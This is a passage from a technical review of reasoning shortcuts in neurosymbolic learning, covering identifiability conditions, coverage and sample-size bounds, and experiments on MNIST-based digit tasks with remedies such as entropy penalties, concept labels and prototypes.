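For an unrestricted extractor, the condition is stronger than necessary for the conclusion, as the dataset of empty streets shows. On that dataset, 1 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 maps fit, so the condition fails. But all 64 are correct on empty streets, and they differ only on scenes with zero probability.

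Marconato and colleagues handle the mismatch by distinguishing a "shortcut predictor" from a "reasoning shortcut". A shortcut predictor assigns the wrong concepts to inputs that the training distribution can produce. Their definition of a reasoning shortcut also counts errors on concept combinations that never occur in training, so a model can have one and still assign the right concepts to every training image. The distinction disappears when the training distribution has full support over concept combinations.

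It is also somewhat hard to say what a map does to an unseen combination, because the map is an average over images of that combination. In the overview, the distribution of those images comes from the training distribution, so it is undefined for a combination with probability zero. Bortolotti and colleagues instead start from a process that generates images from concepts, which can include combinations missing from the training data. Any claim about unseen combinations therefore rests on an assumption about what their images look like, which no amount of training data can supply.

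A factorised extractor does support conclusions about inputs outside the training data, such as the correct reading of 11 when the data contain only 00, 01 and 10. But this assumes that each detector behaves on 11 as it does on the other combinations, and the training labels don't test that assumption.

### Unique solutions on the observed data

He and Li (2025), in *A Learnability Analysis on Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, avoid counting unseen combinations. They analyse an extractor that reads one object at a time, such as a single digit, and assume that it already gives two images the same output if and only if they show the same concept value. The idea is that a pre-trained network may place images of the same digit close together before training on sums, so that training only has to match each group to the right digit.

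Finding the names is a constraint satisfaction problem. Each group is a variable, its possible values are the concept values, and each training example is a constraint. The task is learnable if this problem has exactly one solution. Without the grouping assumption, He and Li reach the same negative result as before. If some label has several possible concept vectors, a sufficiently flexible extractor can minimise the label error without minimising the concept error.

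Coverage matters because each combination missing from the training data removes a constraint. This does no harm if the remaining constraints already imply the missing one. A unique solution assigns a label to every group. Because the extractor classifies each object separately, it then also classifies objects correctly in pairs that never occurred in training.

If there are several solutions, He and Li count the variables on which the solutions disagree. With d such variables among L concept values, the expected concept error with unlimited data is at most d/L. The three solutions for MNIST-Half disagree on three of the five digits, so d/L is 3/5. If the five digits are equally common, a model may misclassify up to 60% of them, although a model that happens to learn the intended solution makes no errors.

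The grouping assumption says that different digits get different outputs, but the constraint problem, as He and Li define it, doesn't require different groups to have different names. Only one of the three solutions to MNIST-Half gives every group a different name, so the task is learnable with that requirement and unlearnable without it, on the same data.

*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* proves that deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts, and so has a unique solution, is coNP-complete. A second solution is easy to verify once found, but no known method quickly confirms in every case that none exists. A simpler test checks only that no swap of two concept values turns one valid mapping into another. When every output must have its own value, passing this test is necessary for uniqueness but not sufficient. The three-value circle passes even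 though it has three valid mappings, because no single swap turns one of them into another.

Wang and colleagues (2023), whose work Marconato and colleagues review, found a simpler test for a shared reader. The test uses inputs in which all the objects have the same value. If each value gives a different label, reducing the label error to zero also reduces the concept error to zero. Digit addition passes because each repeated digit gives a different sum (two 3s make 6, two 4s make 8). Two-bit XOR fails because two 0s and two 1s both have the label 0.

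This test checks only the rules and assumes the data are suitable. Addition passes even when every training pair combines an even and an odd digit, although those pairs don't determine the digits. The guarantee holds if the images in each example are drawn independently from the same pool, since every digit in the pool will then sometimes be paired with itself.

### A condition on labels alone

Yang and colleagues (2024) proposed knowledge complexity, which is the number of concept vectors that the rules exclude for each label, averaged over the label distribution. It depends on the data only through the labels. Its highest possible value is |C| − 1, where |C| is the number of concept vectors, and it reaches this value when every observed label leaves exactly one possible concept vector. As Marconato and colleagues present the theorem, if the value is any lower, some unrestricted extractor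 predicts every label perfectly but has infinite concept risk.

In the driving task, "go" excludes three concept vectors and "stop" excludes one. If half the images have each label, the knowledge complexity is 2, against a maximum of 3. This value is the same whether every "stop" image shows only a red light or the "stop" images are split evenly among red lights alone, pedestrians alone, and both together, so the measure doesn't capture this difference in coverage.

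In the digit task, it can even rise as coverage falls:

| Training pairs, equally frequent | Knowledge complexity (maximum 99) |
|---|---|
| All 100 ordered pairs | 93.3 |
| The ten pairs of equal digits | 95 |
| Only 0 + 0 | 99 |

The last dataset reaches the maximum because a sum of 0 has only one explanation. An extractor with the best fit labels those zeros correctly but can assign any labels to the other nine digits. For a shared reader, the first two datasets determine all ten digits, although their values are below the maximum. Knowledge complexity measures how ambiguous the observed labels are for an unrestricted extractor, and it can't replace checking which combinations occur.

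An extractor can have infinite concept risk even if it is rarely wrong. The concept risk is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the extractor gives to the true concept vector, so it is infinite if the extractor gives the true vector probability zero for even one combination that occurs, however rarely.

### When the model learns its rules too

All these results assume fixed rules. Bortolotti and colleagues extended the theory to concept-based models that learn the inference layer together with the extractor. Because the learned concepts have no names in advance, a grounding only has to be right up to renaming, which means that the concepts may be reordered and their values exchanged, provided that the learned rules undo these changes. They call a best-fitting pair of extractor and rules a joint reasoning shortcut if it isn't right even in this sense. The identifiability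 theorem has the same form as before. Under extremality, if no deterministic joint shortcut exists, every best fit is right up to renaming.

That condition cannot hold for an unrestricted extractor with two or more concepts. The concept map can be any reshuffling of the concept combinations, and the rules can undo it, so the labels are correct everywhere, whatever the support. The driving task has 24 reshufflings, and only eight keep the two concepts separate. One of the other 16 exchanges 10 and 11 and leaves the rest unchanged, so its second output is on when exactly one of the two objects is present. Neither full coverage nor a separate label for every combination excludes this reshuffling.

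With the actual stopping labels and full support, 216 pairs of concept map and rule table fit the driving data. Eight of these pairs are correct up to renaming, and the other 208 are joint shortcuts. When the rule is given, there are 26 shortcuts. If the joint scene is missing, the number of joint shortcuts rises to 376.

A shared reader reduces the number of shortcuts but doesn't always eliminate them. Bortolotti and colleagues counted shortcuts for the task of predicting whether the sum of two digits is odd. With only the digits 0, 1 and 2, there are 11 shortcuts under the given rule and 384 joint shortcuts. With eight digits, there are about 262,000 shortcuts under the given rule and about 5 × 10²⁰ joint shortcuts.

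Much of this growth comes from rule table entries that the model never uses. A reader that gives 0 and 2 the same symbol uses only two of its three symbols, so the data determine four of the nine table entries and leave five free. Each such reader fits the data with 32 different tables. If tables that differ only in unused entries count as one, there are 12 joint shortcuts instead of 384.

If the training data omit a combination of concepts, a model can fit the data perfectly and still mislabel that combination. In one version of the parity task, the training data contain every pair of two even digits, every pair of two odd digits, and every pair with an odd digit first and an even digit second. They omit the pairs with an even digit first and an odd digit second. A model can fit these data by reading each even digit as 0 and each odd digit as 1, then subtracting the second value from the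 first. This gives the correct labels for the three kinds of training pair, which are 0, 0 and 1. For an omitted pair, it gives −1, while the correct label is 1.

The given rule would have labelled the omitted pairs correctly even with this poor extractor, since 0 + 1 is odd, so the wrong label comes from the learned rule. Training on the omitted pairs would correct that rule, but the extractor could still treat all even digits as the same, because replacing one even digit with another never changes the parity label.

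Bortolotti and colleagues trained a concept bottleneck model, which learns both the concepts and the rules, on these incomplete data. Without further supervision, its F1 score on the labels was 0.99 for the kinds of pair it had seen and 0.01 for the omitted ones. Every omitted pair has an odd sum, so the model must have called nearly all of them even. Full concept supervision raised the score on the omitted pairs only to 0.40, as one would expect if missing combinations leave the rules undetermined even when the concepts are good. Supervising the rules alone left the score at 0.01, and supervising both raised it to 0.97.

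A task therefore needs more coverage when the model must also learn the rules. When the rule of addition is given, the ten pairs of equal digits fully determine a shared reader. If the model has to learn an arbitrary table of sums, those pairs still force it to use a different symbol for each digit, but they determine only ten of the table's 100 entries. Each of the other 90 needs its own example.

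The table compares the requirements for different kinds of model, assuming a probabilistic inference layer wherever the rules are given.

| Extractor and rules | Required coverage | Where the conclusion holds |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted extractor, given rules, one concept vector for each observed label | Any support | Inputs that the training distribution can produce |
| Unrestricted extractor, given rules, only the identity fits | Every combination, each with its own label | All combinations |
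| Factorised extractor, given rules | Enough combinations to exclude every other factorised map, such as 00, 01 and 10 in the driving task | All combinations, if the extractor is also factorised on unseen ones |
| Correct grouping of single objects, given rules (He and Li) | Enough combinations for a unique solution | Every object, in any combination |
| Unrestricted extractor, learned rules, two or more concepts | No coverage is enough | Nowhere guaranteed |
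| Shared reader, learned table of digit sums | All 100 ordered pairs | All pairs, up to renaming |

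## How often must a combination appear?

With unlimited data, only the support matters, not how often each combination occurs. Real datasets are finite, so a rare combination may be missing by chance.

Suppose a combination has probability p and the n training examples are independent. Each example lacks the combination with probability 1 − p, so the whole dataset lacks it with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

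For p = 1/10,000 and n = 16,000, the chance that a dataset contains no examples of the combination is about 20%, even though the average is 1.6. Reducing this chance to 5% takes a dataset of about 30,000 examples, and reducing it to 1% takes about 46,000.

A combination can be this rare even if its concepts are fairly common. Suppose one image in 100 shows a pedestrian, and 99 out of 100 of those pedestrians are at a red light. About 160 of the 16,000 images then show a pedestrian, but the probability that an image shows a pedestrian without a red light is only 1/10,000. If the training data lacks this combination, the pedestrian detector can stay permanently off.

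If grounding depends on several combinations, all of them must appear in the training data. With B such combinations, each with probability at least κ, the chance that at least one is missing after n examples is at most B(1 − κ)ⁿ. This falls below δ once n reaches (1/κ) · ln(B/δ). He and Li prove a sample size of the same form for tasks whose constraints have a unique solution. The probability of the rarest combination affects the required n far more than the number of combinations does. In the digit task with uniform digits, 691 examples give at least a 99% chance of seeing all ten pairs of equal digits, and 921 do the same for all 100 ordered pairs. Halving κ would double both numbers.

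These figures assume that the examples are independent. A thousand consecutive video frames of one pedestrian crossing a road count as little more than one example, so n should be closer to the number of separate scenes than to the number of frames.

### A shortcut that costs one label in ten thousand

Suppose the red-light detector works and the pedestrian detector is always off. With the frequencies above, the car gets every label right except on lone pedestrians, so its label accuracy is 99.99%. Yet it misses every pedestrian, including the 99% who are at a red light. In general, a shortcut that fails only on a combination of probability p lowers label accuracy by only p, however many concepts it gets wrong elsewhere.

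A validation set is unlikely to expose the shortcut. A sample of 4,000 independent images has a 67% chance of containing no lone pedestrian. Ordinary errors also hide the drop in accuracy. If the network mislabels 2% of images for unrelated reasons, the accuracy measured on 4,000 images has a standard error of 0.22 percentage points, while the shortcut lowers accuracy by only 0.01 points. It would take almost eight million images to bring two standard errors down to 0.01 points. Looking at individual mistakes would be more useful, provided the validation set contains a lone pedestrian and someone notices what went wrong.

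Training has a similar problem because the loss is an average over images. Let q be the probability that the pedestrian detector gives to a real pedestrian. At a red light, q has no effect on the loss, since the other detector already guarantees "stop". Only lone pedestrians contribute, and their contribution to the average loss is

p · (−ln q)

For q = 0.01 and p = 1/10,000, this is 0.00046. Lowering the probability of the correct label from 0.99 to 0.98 on all the other images would add over 20 times as much to the loss. Training can therefore reduce the loss substantially while the pedestrian detector stays almost useless.

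The logarithmic loss still penalizes the detector for a low q, since −ln q grows without limit as q approaches zero, and the best fit still has q = 1 if lone pedestrians occur at all. But if each training step uses 64 images, only about one step in 157 includes a lone pedestrian, and engineers often stop training when the validation results level off.

A large network can also fit one or two images of a lone pedestrian without learning to detect pedestrians, for instance by memorising the images' backgrounds. In the theory, the equation for a combination applies to every image of it that the distribution can produce, but a single training image enforces much less. Engineers could give rare combinations more weight, but they would first have to find them, and the label "stop" doesn't distinguish images of a lone pedestrian from images of a red light.

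### From label errors to concept errors

Concepts can be wrong even when label error is low. *On Learning Latent Models with Multi-Instance Weak Supervision* (Wang, Tsamoura and Roth, 2023) gives a condition that rules this out when the same network reads all k objects in an input. The condition, now usually called k-unambiguity, is the test on repeated values from the previous section. It requires that k copies of one concept value never give the same label as k copies of another. Sums, products and maxima of digits all meet it.

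The paper's problem setting assumes that each training example consists of k objects drawn independently from one distribution. The rule then computes the label from the objects' true values.

The proof is short for k = 2. Let E_ij be the probability that a random image shows value i and the network reads it as j. The concept risk R_C, the share of misread objects, is the sum of E_ij over all i ≠ j. Because the two images are independent, both show i and both get the reading j with probability E_ij². By k-unambiguity, the label is then wrong. The label risk R_Y, the share of wrong labels, is therefore at least the sum of these squares. With c concept values there are c(c − 1) kinds of misreading, and the sum of squares is smallest when the errors are spread evenly over them. This gives

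R_C ≤ √( c(c − 1) · R_Y )

For k objects, the label risk enters to the power 1/k instead of 1/2. With two digits, c(c − 1) is 90, and the guarantee is weak unless the label risk is tiny:

| Label risk | Guaranteed limit on the concept risk |
|---|---|
| 1% | 95% |
| 0.01% | 9.5% |
| 0.0001% | 0.95% |

To bring the concept risk down to ε with high probability, Wang and colleagues' theorem requires a number of examples that grows as c^(2k−2)/ε^k, times logarithmic factors and a measure of how flexible the network is. For two digits (c = 10, k = 2), the main factor is 100/ε², which is 10,000 for ε = 10% and a million for ε = 1%. The theorem leaves a constant unspecified, so these figures show how the requirement grows, not actual dataset sizes. Reducing the concept risk tenfold takes at least 100 times as many examples with two objects, and at least 1,000 times as many with three.

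For addition, this is far too pessimistic. If the network misreads exactly one of two digits, which happens with probability 2R_C(1 − R_C), the sum is always wrong. At a label risk of 1%, the concept risk must be either at most about 0.5% or at least about 99.5%, and the general bound of 95% rules out the second possibility. Wang and colleagues prove that once the label risk is small, the concept risk shrinks in proportion to it if the rule is k-unambiguous and changing the value of one particular object always changes the label. The number of examples needed then grows roughly as 1/ε. Multiplication fails the second condition, because a product with one zero stays at zero whatever the other digits are. In their experiments on weighted sums with known weights, digit accuracy was above 98% even with ten digits per example, which fits the faster rate.

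The extension to several networks does not cover the driving task, which has two different detectors. It requires that changing either concept changes the label, whatever the value of the other. The stopping rule fails this requirement because a pedestrian makes no difference to the label at a red light. No guarantee can hold for every distribution in this task, because if every image shows a red light, the labels carry no information about pedestrians.

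A bound is still possible for a particular distribution, but it depends on the probability of the rare combination. If the red-light detector is correct and the pedestrian detector misses a fraction m of pedestrians in every kind of scene, the label risk is p · m, where p is again the probability of a lone pedestrian. With p = 1/10,000, ensuring that the car misses at most 1% of pedestrians requires a label risk of at most one in a million.

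### What independent sampling takes for granted

The proof of the general bound uses only inputs whose objects all have the same value, and independent sampling ensures that these occur. The theorem's sampling assumption therefore includes a coverage condition. If a digit makes up a share r of the images, an input of k digits contains only that digit with probability r^k. For a digit that makes up 1% of images, the probability for a pair is 1/10,000, the same as for the lone pedestrian.

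In their overview, Marconato and colleagues restate the result for any training distribution, without mentioning independent draws. That version is false, as shown by a sum task with only the digits 0 and 1, in which every training pair contains one of each. The rule is k-unambiguous, since 0 + 0 = 0 and 1 + 1 = 2. But every training label is 1, so a reader that swaps the digits gets every label right and every digit wrong. Its label risk is 0, so the bound would imply a concept risk of 0, but its concept risk is 1.

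Independent draws couldn't produce this dataset, because at least half of the pairs would contain equal digits. If the draws were independent and 0 and 1 were equally common, the swapping reader would mislabel exactly half of the examples. The bound would then allow a concept risk of √(2 × ½) = 1. This reader's concept risk is 1, so the bound can't be improved in this case.

Bringing back a few equal pairs isn't enough in practice. If one example in 10,000 is an equal pair, the swapping reader still gets 99.99% of labels right while misreading every digit. The equal pairs rule it out in theory, but errors this rare do very little to push training away from it.

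Sums can sometimes identify the digits without equal pairs. If the data contain all the other pairs of the ten digits, odd cycles such as 0 + 1, 1 + 2 and 0 + 2 still determine every digit, even though the proof of the bound relies on counting equal pairs. Equal pairs are therefore one sufficient form of coverage for sums, and data without them need a different check.

### Why zeros are hard to learn from maxima

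Even when draws are independent and every combination is in the support, the rule can make some concept values much harder to learn than others. Tsamoura, Wang and Roth (2025) study this effect in *Imbalances in Neurosymbolic Learning*. Their main example uses pairs of digits, with each pair labelled by its larger digit. They worked it out in an earlier version of the paper, *On Characterizing and Mitigating Imbalances in Multi-Instance Partial Label Learning* (Wang, Tsamoura and Roth, 2024).

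If all ten digits are equally common, 0 is the hardest digit to learn. The label is 0 for only 1% of pairs, compared with 19% for 9. A network that reads every 0 as a 1 still has a label accuracy of 99%, because the maximum changes only for the pair 0, 0. Reading every 9 as an 8 would lower label accuracy by 19 percentage points.

If instead the ten labels are equally common, 0 becomes the easiest digit. The pair 0, 0 must then make up 10% of the data, which means that about 32% of the digits are 0 and only about 5% are 9. A label of 0 also reveals both digits, while a label of 9 reveals only that at least one of them is a 9. The difference shows up if a network misreads a random tenth of one digit and makes no other mistakes:

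| Data | Label errors if a tenth of 0s become 1 | Label errors if a tenth of 9s become 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Digits equally common | 0.19% | 1.81% |
| Labels equally common | 1.90% | 0.98% |

Tsamoura and colleagues derive a worst-case error bound for each concept value. They describe a network by a table of the probabilities that it reads one value as another. The bound for value j is the highest error rate on j among all tables that produce a given label risk. It depends on both the rule and the frequencies of the values. It doesn't require k-unambiguity, but it assumes that objects are independent and that the chance of misreading an object depends only on its value.

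For the maximum task, the computed bounds rank 0 as the hardest digit in the first case and the easiest in the second. A classifier trained on equally common digits also performed worst on 0. The curves are approximate because they come from a local numerical search that can miss the true worst case.

Both of their corrections use the frequencies of the hidden digits, which they estimate from the labels alone. If the digits are independent, the share of pairs with label 0 is the square of the share of 0s, the share with label 1 gives the next equation, and so on. One correction works during training. For each batch, it trains the network on provisional concept labels that agree with the rule, roughly match the estimated frequencies, and stay close to the network's current predictions. The other correction, CAROT, adjusts the predictions on a batch of test images towards the estimated frequencies,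 without changing training.

The 2024 version reports the following accuracies on balanced data, each averaged over three runs. In the last task, each input is a pair of photographs, and the label is the closest category that contains both objects, such as "land animal".

| Task | Standard training | Correction in training | CAROT alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum of 3 digits | 84.2% | 96.1% | 84.6% |
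| Maximum of 4 digits | 73.8% | 78.3% | 73.1% |
| Maximum of 5 digits | 59.9% | 59.9% | 60.3% |
| Closest shared category | 69.8% | 80.2% | 69.8% |

The correction in training helps a lot in two of the four tasks and not at all with five digits, where the label 0 has a probability of 1/100,000. CAROT alone makes almost no difference here. The largest improvements across all the experiments were about 14%. With only three runs, some of the smaller differences could be chance. Standard training had a standard deviation of 12 points for the maximum of three digits. The table averages over all classes, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the hardest ones.

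Matching frequencies can rule out a wrong grounding only if that grounding changes them. Reading every 0 as a 1 leaves no 0s, which is easy to notice. But if all ten digits are equally common and every training pair combines an even and an odd digit, swapping 0 with 1, 2 with 3 and so on leaves each digit at exactly 10%, so knowing the correct frequencies would not help. The method for estimating them from labels would also be invalid, because the digits in a pair are not independent.

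## What happens in experiments with full and with partial coverage?

Counting the groundings that fit the data does not show which one a network will learn. Training might favour the intended grounding, for instance because images of the same digit look alike. Researchers can test this by withholding the concept labels during training and using them afterwards to check which grounding the network learned.

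### Every combination in the training data

Marconato and colleagues ran the basic experiments in 2023 with DeepProbLog, Logic Tensor Networks and the Semantic Loss. The Semantic Loss penalizes a network for putting probability on concept combinations that violate the rules. In their version, a small extra network predicts the label from the concepts, so the rules guide training but don't compute the label.

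The first task was three-bit XOR, in which the label is 1 if the number of ones is odd. The networks received the bits directly, not as images, so poor image recognition could not cause errors. The second was the digit task with all 100 pairs. For each predictor, the researchers trained networks from new random starting points until 30 had reached a likelihood of at least 0.95, then measured how many had learned a shortcut.

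| Task | Extractor | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-bit XOR | reads all bits together | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Digit sums | reads both images together | 96.7% | 82.9% | 100% |
| Three-bit XOR | factorised | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Digit sums | factorised | 0% | 0% | 0% |

(The 82.9% can't be a share of exactly 30 runs, but it would fit 29 out of 35.)

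The high percentages are unsurprising because 65,536 maps fit the XOR data and about 5 × 10⁷⁸ fit the digit sums when the extractor is unrestricted. A random choice among the digit maps would almost never pick the intended one, yet a few networks learned it. Image networks probably tend to treat similar images alike, but this tendency is far too weak to rely on.

The zeros agree with the counts for a shared reader, where only the intended map is possible in both tasks. For XOR, this depends on the number of bits. Flipping every bit preserves the label when the number of bits is even, but flipping all three changes it, because an odd number of ones becomes an even number. The result also depends on sharing, because three separate readers could flip any two of the bits without changing the label.

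Bortolotti and colleagues trained DeepProbLog in 2024 on four-bit XOR with a separate reader for each bit. Label accuracy was 0.99, but concept accuracy was 0.51, with a standard deviation of 0.06 over five runs. Separate readers can flip any two bits, or all four, and still get every label right. There are seven such wrong mappings, and six of them misread exactly half of the bits, which is probably what happened in most runs. More complete data would not have helped, because all seven give the correct label for all 16 combinations of bits.

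Even when a network has learned the right digits, it can occasionally misread one and still give the right label. Xu (2026), in *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries*, trained models on arithmetic with MNIST digits, with ten runs per task. In all 94 cases where a model misread the digits but gave the right label, the label was a product of 0. If one digit is 0, misreading the other doesn't change the product. When Xu changed the rule so that 7 acted as 0 had, the errors moved to 7. Xu observed 9.4 such cases per run, and the models' ordinary error rates would produce about 6.2, so most of them look like chance misreadings rather than a wrong grounding.

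### Sixteen of the 100 digit pairs

MNIST-EvenOdd, the benchmark whose training pairs never mix even and odd digits, tests a shared reader on partial coverage. Its 6,720 training examples contain only eight different sums:

- 0 + 6 = 6, 2 + 8 = 10, 4 + 6 = 10 and 4 + 8 = 12
- 1 + 5 = 6, 3 + 7 = 10, 1 + 9 = 10 and 3 + 9 = 12

Counting both orders, these are 16 of the 100 pairs. Every digit appears, and each of these pairs has hundreds of examples, so the dataset has plenty of images but few combinations.

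In the graph of sums, the even digits form the chain 0–6–4–8–2 and the odd digits form the chain 5–1–9–3–7. Neither contains an odd cycle, so each chain can shift. For the even digits, a reader can add a number to 0, 2 and 4 and subtract it from 6 and 8. Six shifts keep all the values between 0 and 9:

| Shift | Reading of 0 | Reading of 2 | Reading of 4 | Reading of 6 | Reading of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
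| 0 (intended) | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 1 | 3 |

The odd digits also have six readings, in which 1 and 3 go up while 5, 7 and 9 go down. That makes 6 × 6 = 36 readings, of which 35 are shortcuts.

Marconato and colleagues give 7 × 7 = 49, and their figure also includes the intended reading. The difference comes from a mistake in how they count the possible readings of the 8. They exclude 3, although the last row of the table shows that it works, and they include 2 and 9, which would require reading the 4 as 10 and the 0 as −1, respectively.

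All three predictors used a shared reader, the kind that had never learned a shortcut from all 100 pairs. On MNIST-EvenOdd, they scored as follows:

| Predictor | F1 on labels | F1 on concepts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.851 | 0.001 |
| Semantic Loss | 0.993 | 0.002 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 0.981 | 0.003 |

Concept scores can be this close to zero because any shift other than 0 misreads all five digits in its chain. DeepProbLog's label score is too low for a best fit, so shortcuts alone don't explain its errors.

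In their best runs, DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks used only three distinct digit values. Only two of the 36 readings do this, one with 3, 5 and 7 and the other with 2, 4 and 6. The first turns every training example into 3 + 3, 5 + 5, 3 + 7 or 5 + 7, in either order. Such a result would be rare if all 36 readings were equally likely, so training seems to favour readings that merge many digits.

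### Penalties and labels for two digits

Marconato and colleagues then tried three remedies on the same pairs. The first was reconstruction, in which a second network is trained to redraw the images from the predicted digits and some extra variables for handwriting style. The second was an entropy penalty, which encourages the model to use all ten digit values about equally often. The third was concept supervision, with a digit label for every image of a 4 or a 9. The table shows the F1 score on the concepts.

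| Added to training | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.003 |
| Reconstruction | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| Entropy | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.539 |
| Concept labels | 0.001 | 0.215 | 0.002 |
| Reconstruction and entropy | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.381 |
| Reconstruction and concept labels | 0.019 | 0.615 | 0.002 |
| Entropy and concept labels | 0.880 | 0.415 | 0.986 |
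| All three | 0.962 | 0.472 | 0.985 |

In theory, the concept labels were enough to identify the correct grounding, but training did not find it. Reading the 4 correctly determines the rest of the even chain, and reading the 9 correctly determines the rest of the odd one, so only the intended reading fits. DeepProbLog still misread digits, including the 4s and 9s. For Logic Tensor Networks, the researchers gave the concept labels a weight of only 0.01 because the labels interfered with the rest of the training.

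The 36 readings plausibly explain why combining the entropy penalty with concept labels succeeds. Only two of them give every digit a different value. One is the intended reading, and the other shifts both chains by 5, so that the even digits take the odd values and vice versa. The entropy penalty favours these two over readings that merge digits, and the labels for 4 and 9 then rule out the shifted one. Reconstruction cannot rule it out, because a decoder can redraw the images equally well from either reading.

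The explanation doesn't apply to the Semantic Loss, whose extra network can learn to produce the right sums from wrong digits. Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025) repeated the comparison in *Right for the Right Reasons* and found much the same pattern. With entropy and concept labels, concept scores were 0.96 for DeepProbLog and 0.98 for Logic Tensor Networks, but 0.31 for the Semantic Loss. With entropy alone, DeepProbLog again used only three digit values, so the entropy penalty doesn't reliably prevent merging.

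### A second task in place of more pairs

MNIST-AddMul, also from the 2023 paper, has even fewer combinations. Its three pairs are 0 and 1, 0 and 2, and 1 and 3. Marconato and colleagues trained shared readers to predict the sum, the product or both.

| Labels | Readings that fit | DeepProbLog, concept F1 | Semantic Loss, concept F1 | Logic Tensor Networks, concept F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
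| Product | 20 | 0.376 | 0.761 | 0.781 |
| Both | 1 | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.983 |

With sums alone, the graph rule leaves one wrong reading, in which every digit is wrong. With products alone, 1 × 3 = 3 allows the 1 to be read as either 1 or 3. The 0 must then be read as 0, but the 2 can be read as anything, because it occurs only in a product with 0. This gives 2 × 10 = 20 readings for a network with ten possible outputs. The paper counts eight, allowing only four values for the 2. The Semantic Loss and Logic Tensor Networks never read the 2 correctly in their best runs, which fits their scores of a little over 0.75.

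A second task adds an equation for each pair that is already in the data. If the sum and the product of two numbers are both known, the numbers are the two solutions of

x² − (sum) · x + (product) = 0

The two labels therefore determine the values in a pair, but not which image has which value. The overlap between pairs determines that. The first pair has the values 0 and 1, and the second has 0 and 2, so the digit that appears in both must be a 0. The other digit is then a 1 in the first pair and a 2 in the second. Without the product labels, adding the pair 1 and 2 with its sum would also have identified all three digits.

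This works only if the pairs overlap, as they do within each chain of MNIST-EvenOdd. Adding product labels there would rule out every reading except the intended one, even with no new combinations.

### One labelled image per digit

Andolfi and Giunchiglia's own method keeps the 16 pairs of MNIST-EvenOdd and adds one labelled image of each digit. A network turns every image into a list of numbers, z, called its embedding. The embedding of the labelled 4 serves as the prototype for "4", and with several labelled 4s the prototype would be their average. The probability that a new image shows digit c depends on how close its embedding is to each prototype m:

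p(c | x) = exp(−‖z − m_c‖²) / Σ_c′ exp(−‖z − m_c′‖²)

The inference layer then derives the sum from these probabilities as usual. During training, the method recomputes the prototypes whenever the network changes. This makes it hard for the network to classify all the 4s as another digit, because a change that moves their embeddings will usually also move the labelled 4, and so the prototype.

| Predictor | Concept F1, no digit labels | Ordinary network pretrained on the labelled images | Prototypes |
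|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Semantic Loss | 0.04 | 0.42 | 0.98 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.95 |

The middle column helps separate the effect of the labels from that of the prototypes. The networks in that column saw the same ten labelled images, plus more than 150 altered copies, and improved considerably, but their results varied a lot between runs. The prototypes account for most of the remaining improvement.

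Andolfi and Giunchiglia also varied the number of training pairs with known sums, from 10% to 100% of the dataset, without adding new combinations. As the number grew, the prototype models settled on stable solutions, but ordinary extractors remained erratic. More examples of the same 16 pairs therefore did not make up for using the digit labels less effectively.

Their theoretical result assumes that all images of the same digit lie closest to the same prototype and that different digits lie closest to different prototypes, although a prototype may have the wrong name. Under this clustering assumption, labelling one image names its whole cluster, so it rules out as many shortcuts as labelling every image of that digit. He and Li make a similar grouping assumption.

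For MNIST-EvenOdd, the assumption would exclude every reading that merges digits, leaving only the intended reading and the one that swaps even and odd. A single labelled image of any digit would then be enough to choose between them. In the experiments, however, concept quality fell as more digits lacked a labelled example. On Kand-Logic, a task with coloured shapes, DeepProbLog's concept F1 dropped from 0.94 to 0.65 when one concept had no labelled example, and to 0.42 when two had none. Good clusters evidently don't form by themselves, and the labelled examples help to create them. On the dashcam images of BDD-OIA, the method reached only 0.16.

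### Keeping several readings open

Another approach tries to represent every reading that the data allow. This is difficult for an extractor that predicts each digit independently. Suppose it can read the pair 0 and 6 either correctly or as 5 and 1. If it gives each reading half the probability, it will also produce 0 + 1 and 5 + 6, which have the wrong sum. Training on sums therefore pushes it toward a single reading, which may be wrong.

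*Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* (2025) replaces this extractor with a diffusion model, which starts with both digits hidden and fills them in step by step, taking into account the values already filled in. If it predicts 5 for the first digit, it can predict 1 for the second, and if it predicts 0 for the first, it can predict 6 for the second. It can therefore give probability to both readings and still get the sum right every time. One part of the training loss also rewards uncertainty about the concepts. In the experiments on MNIST-EvenOdd and MNIST-Half, the same image network reads both digits, but the extractor as a whole is no longer factorised, because the prediction for one digit can depend on the value of the other.

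Marconato and colleagues compare the diffusion model in their overview with BEARS, an earlier method that trains an ensemble of extractors. The diffusion model needs only one extractor, and it matched or improved on BEARS in both calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy) and concept accuracy on data unlike the training data.

Better calibration doesn't make the grounding identifiable. A model that spread its probability evenly over the six readings of the even digits would show its uncertainty, but would still give each digit's true value a probability of only 1/6.

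### Adding pairs one at a time

None of these remedies changes which pairs the data contain. The closest test of coverage in the 2023 experiments is the comparison between all 100 pairs and the 16 pairs of MNIST-EvenOdd. Shared readers learned no shortcuts with all 100 pairs but misread almost every digit with the 16. The equations predict this difference, but the experiments don't isolate coverage as its cause, because the training set also shrank from 42,000 examples to 6,720 and the 100-pair experiment included only networks that had reached a high likelihood.

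Counting maps can isolate the effect of coverage, though it involves no training. Bortolotti and colleagues used their counting software on three-bit XOR and found 24 maps when the data contain all eight combinations and 192 when the data contain only one. Both figures include the intended map and count the six possible orders of the bits separately.

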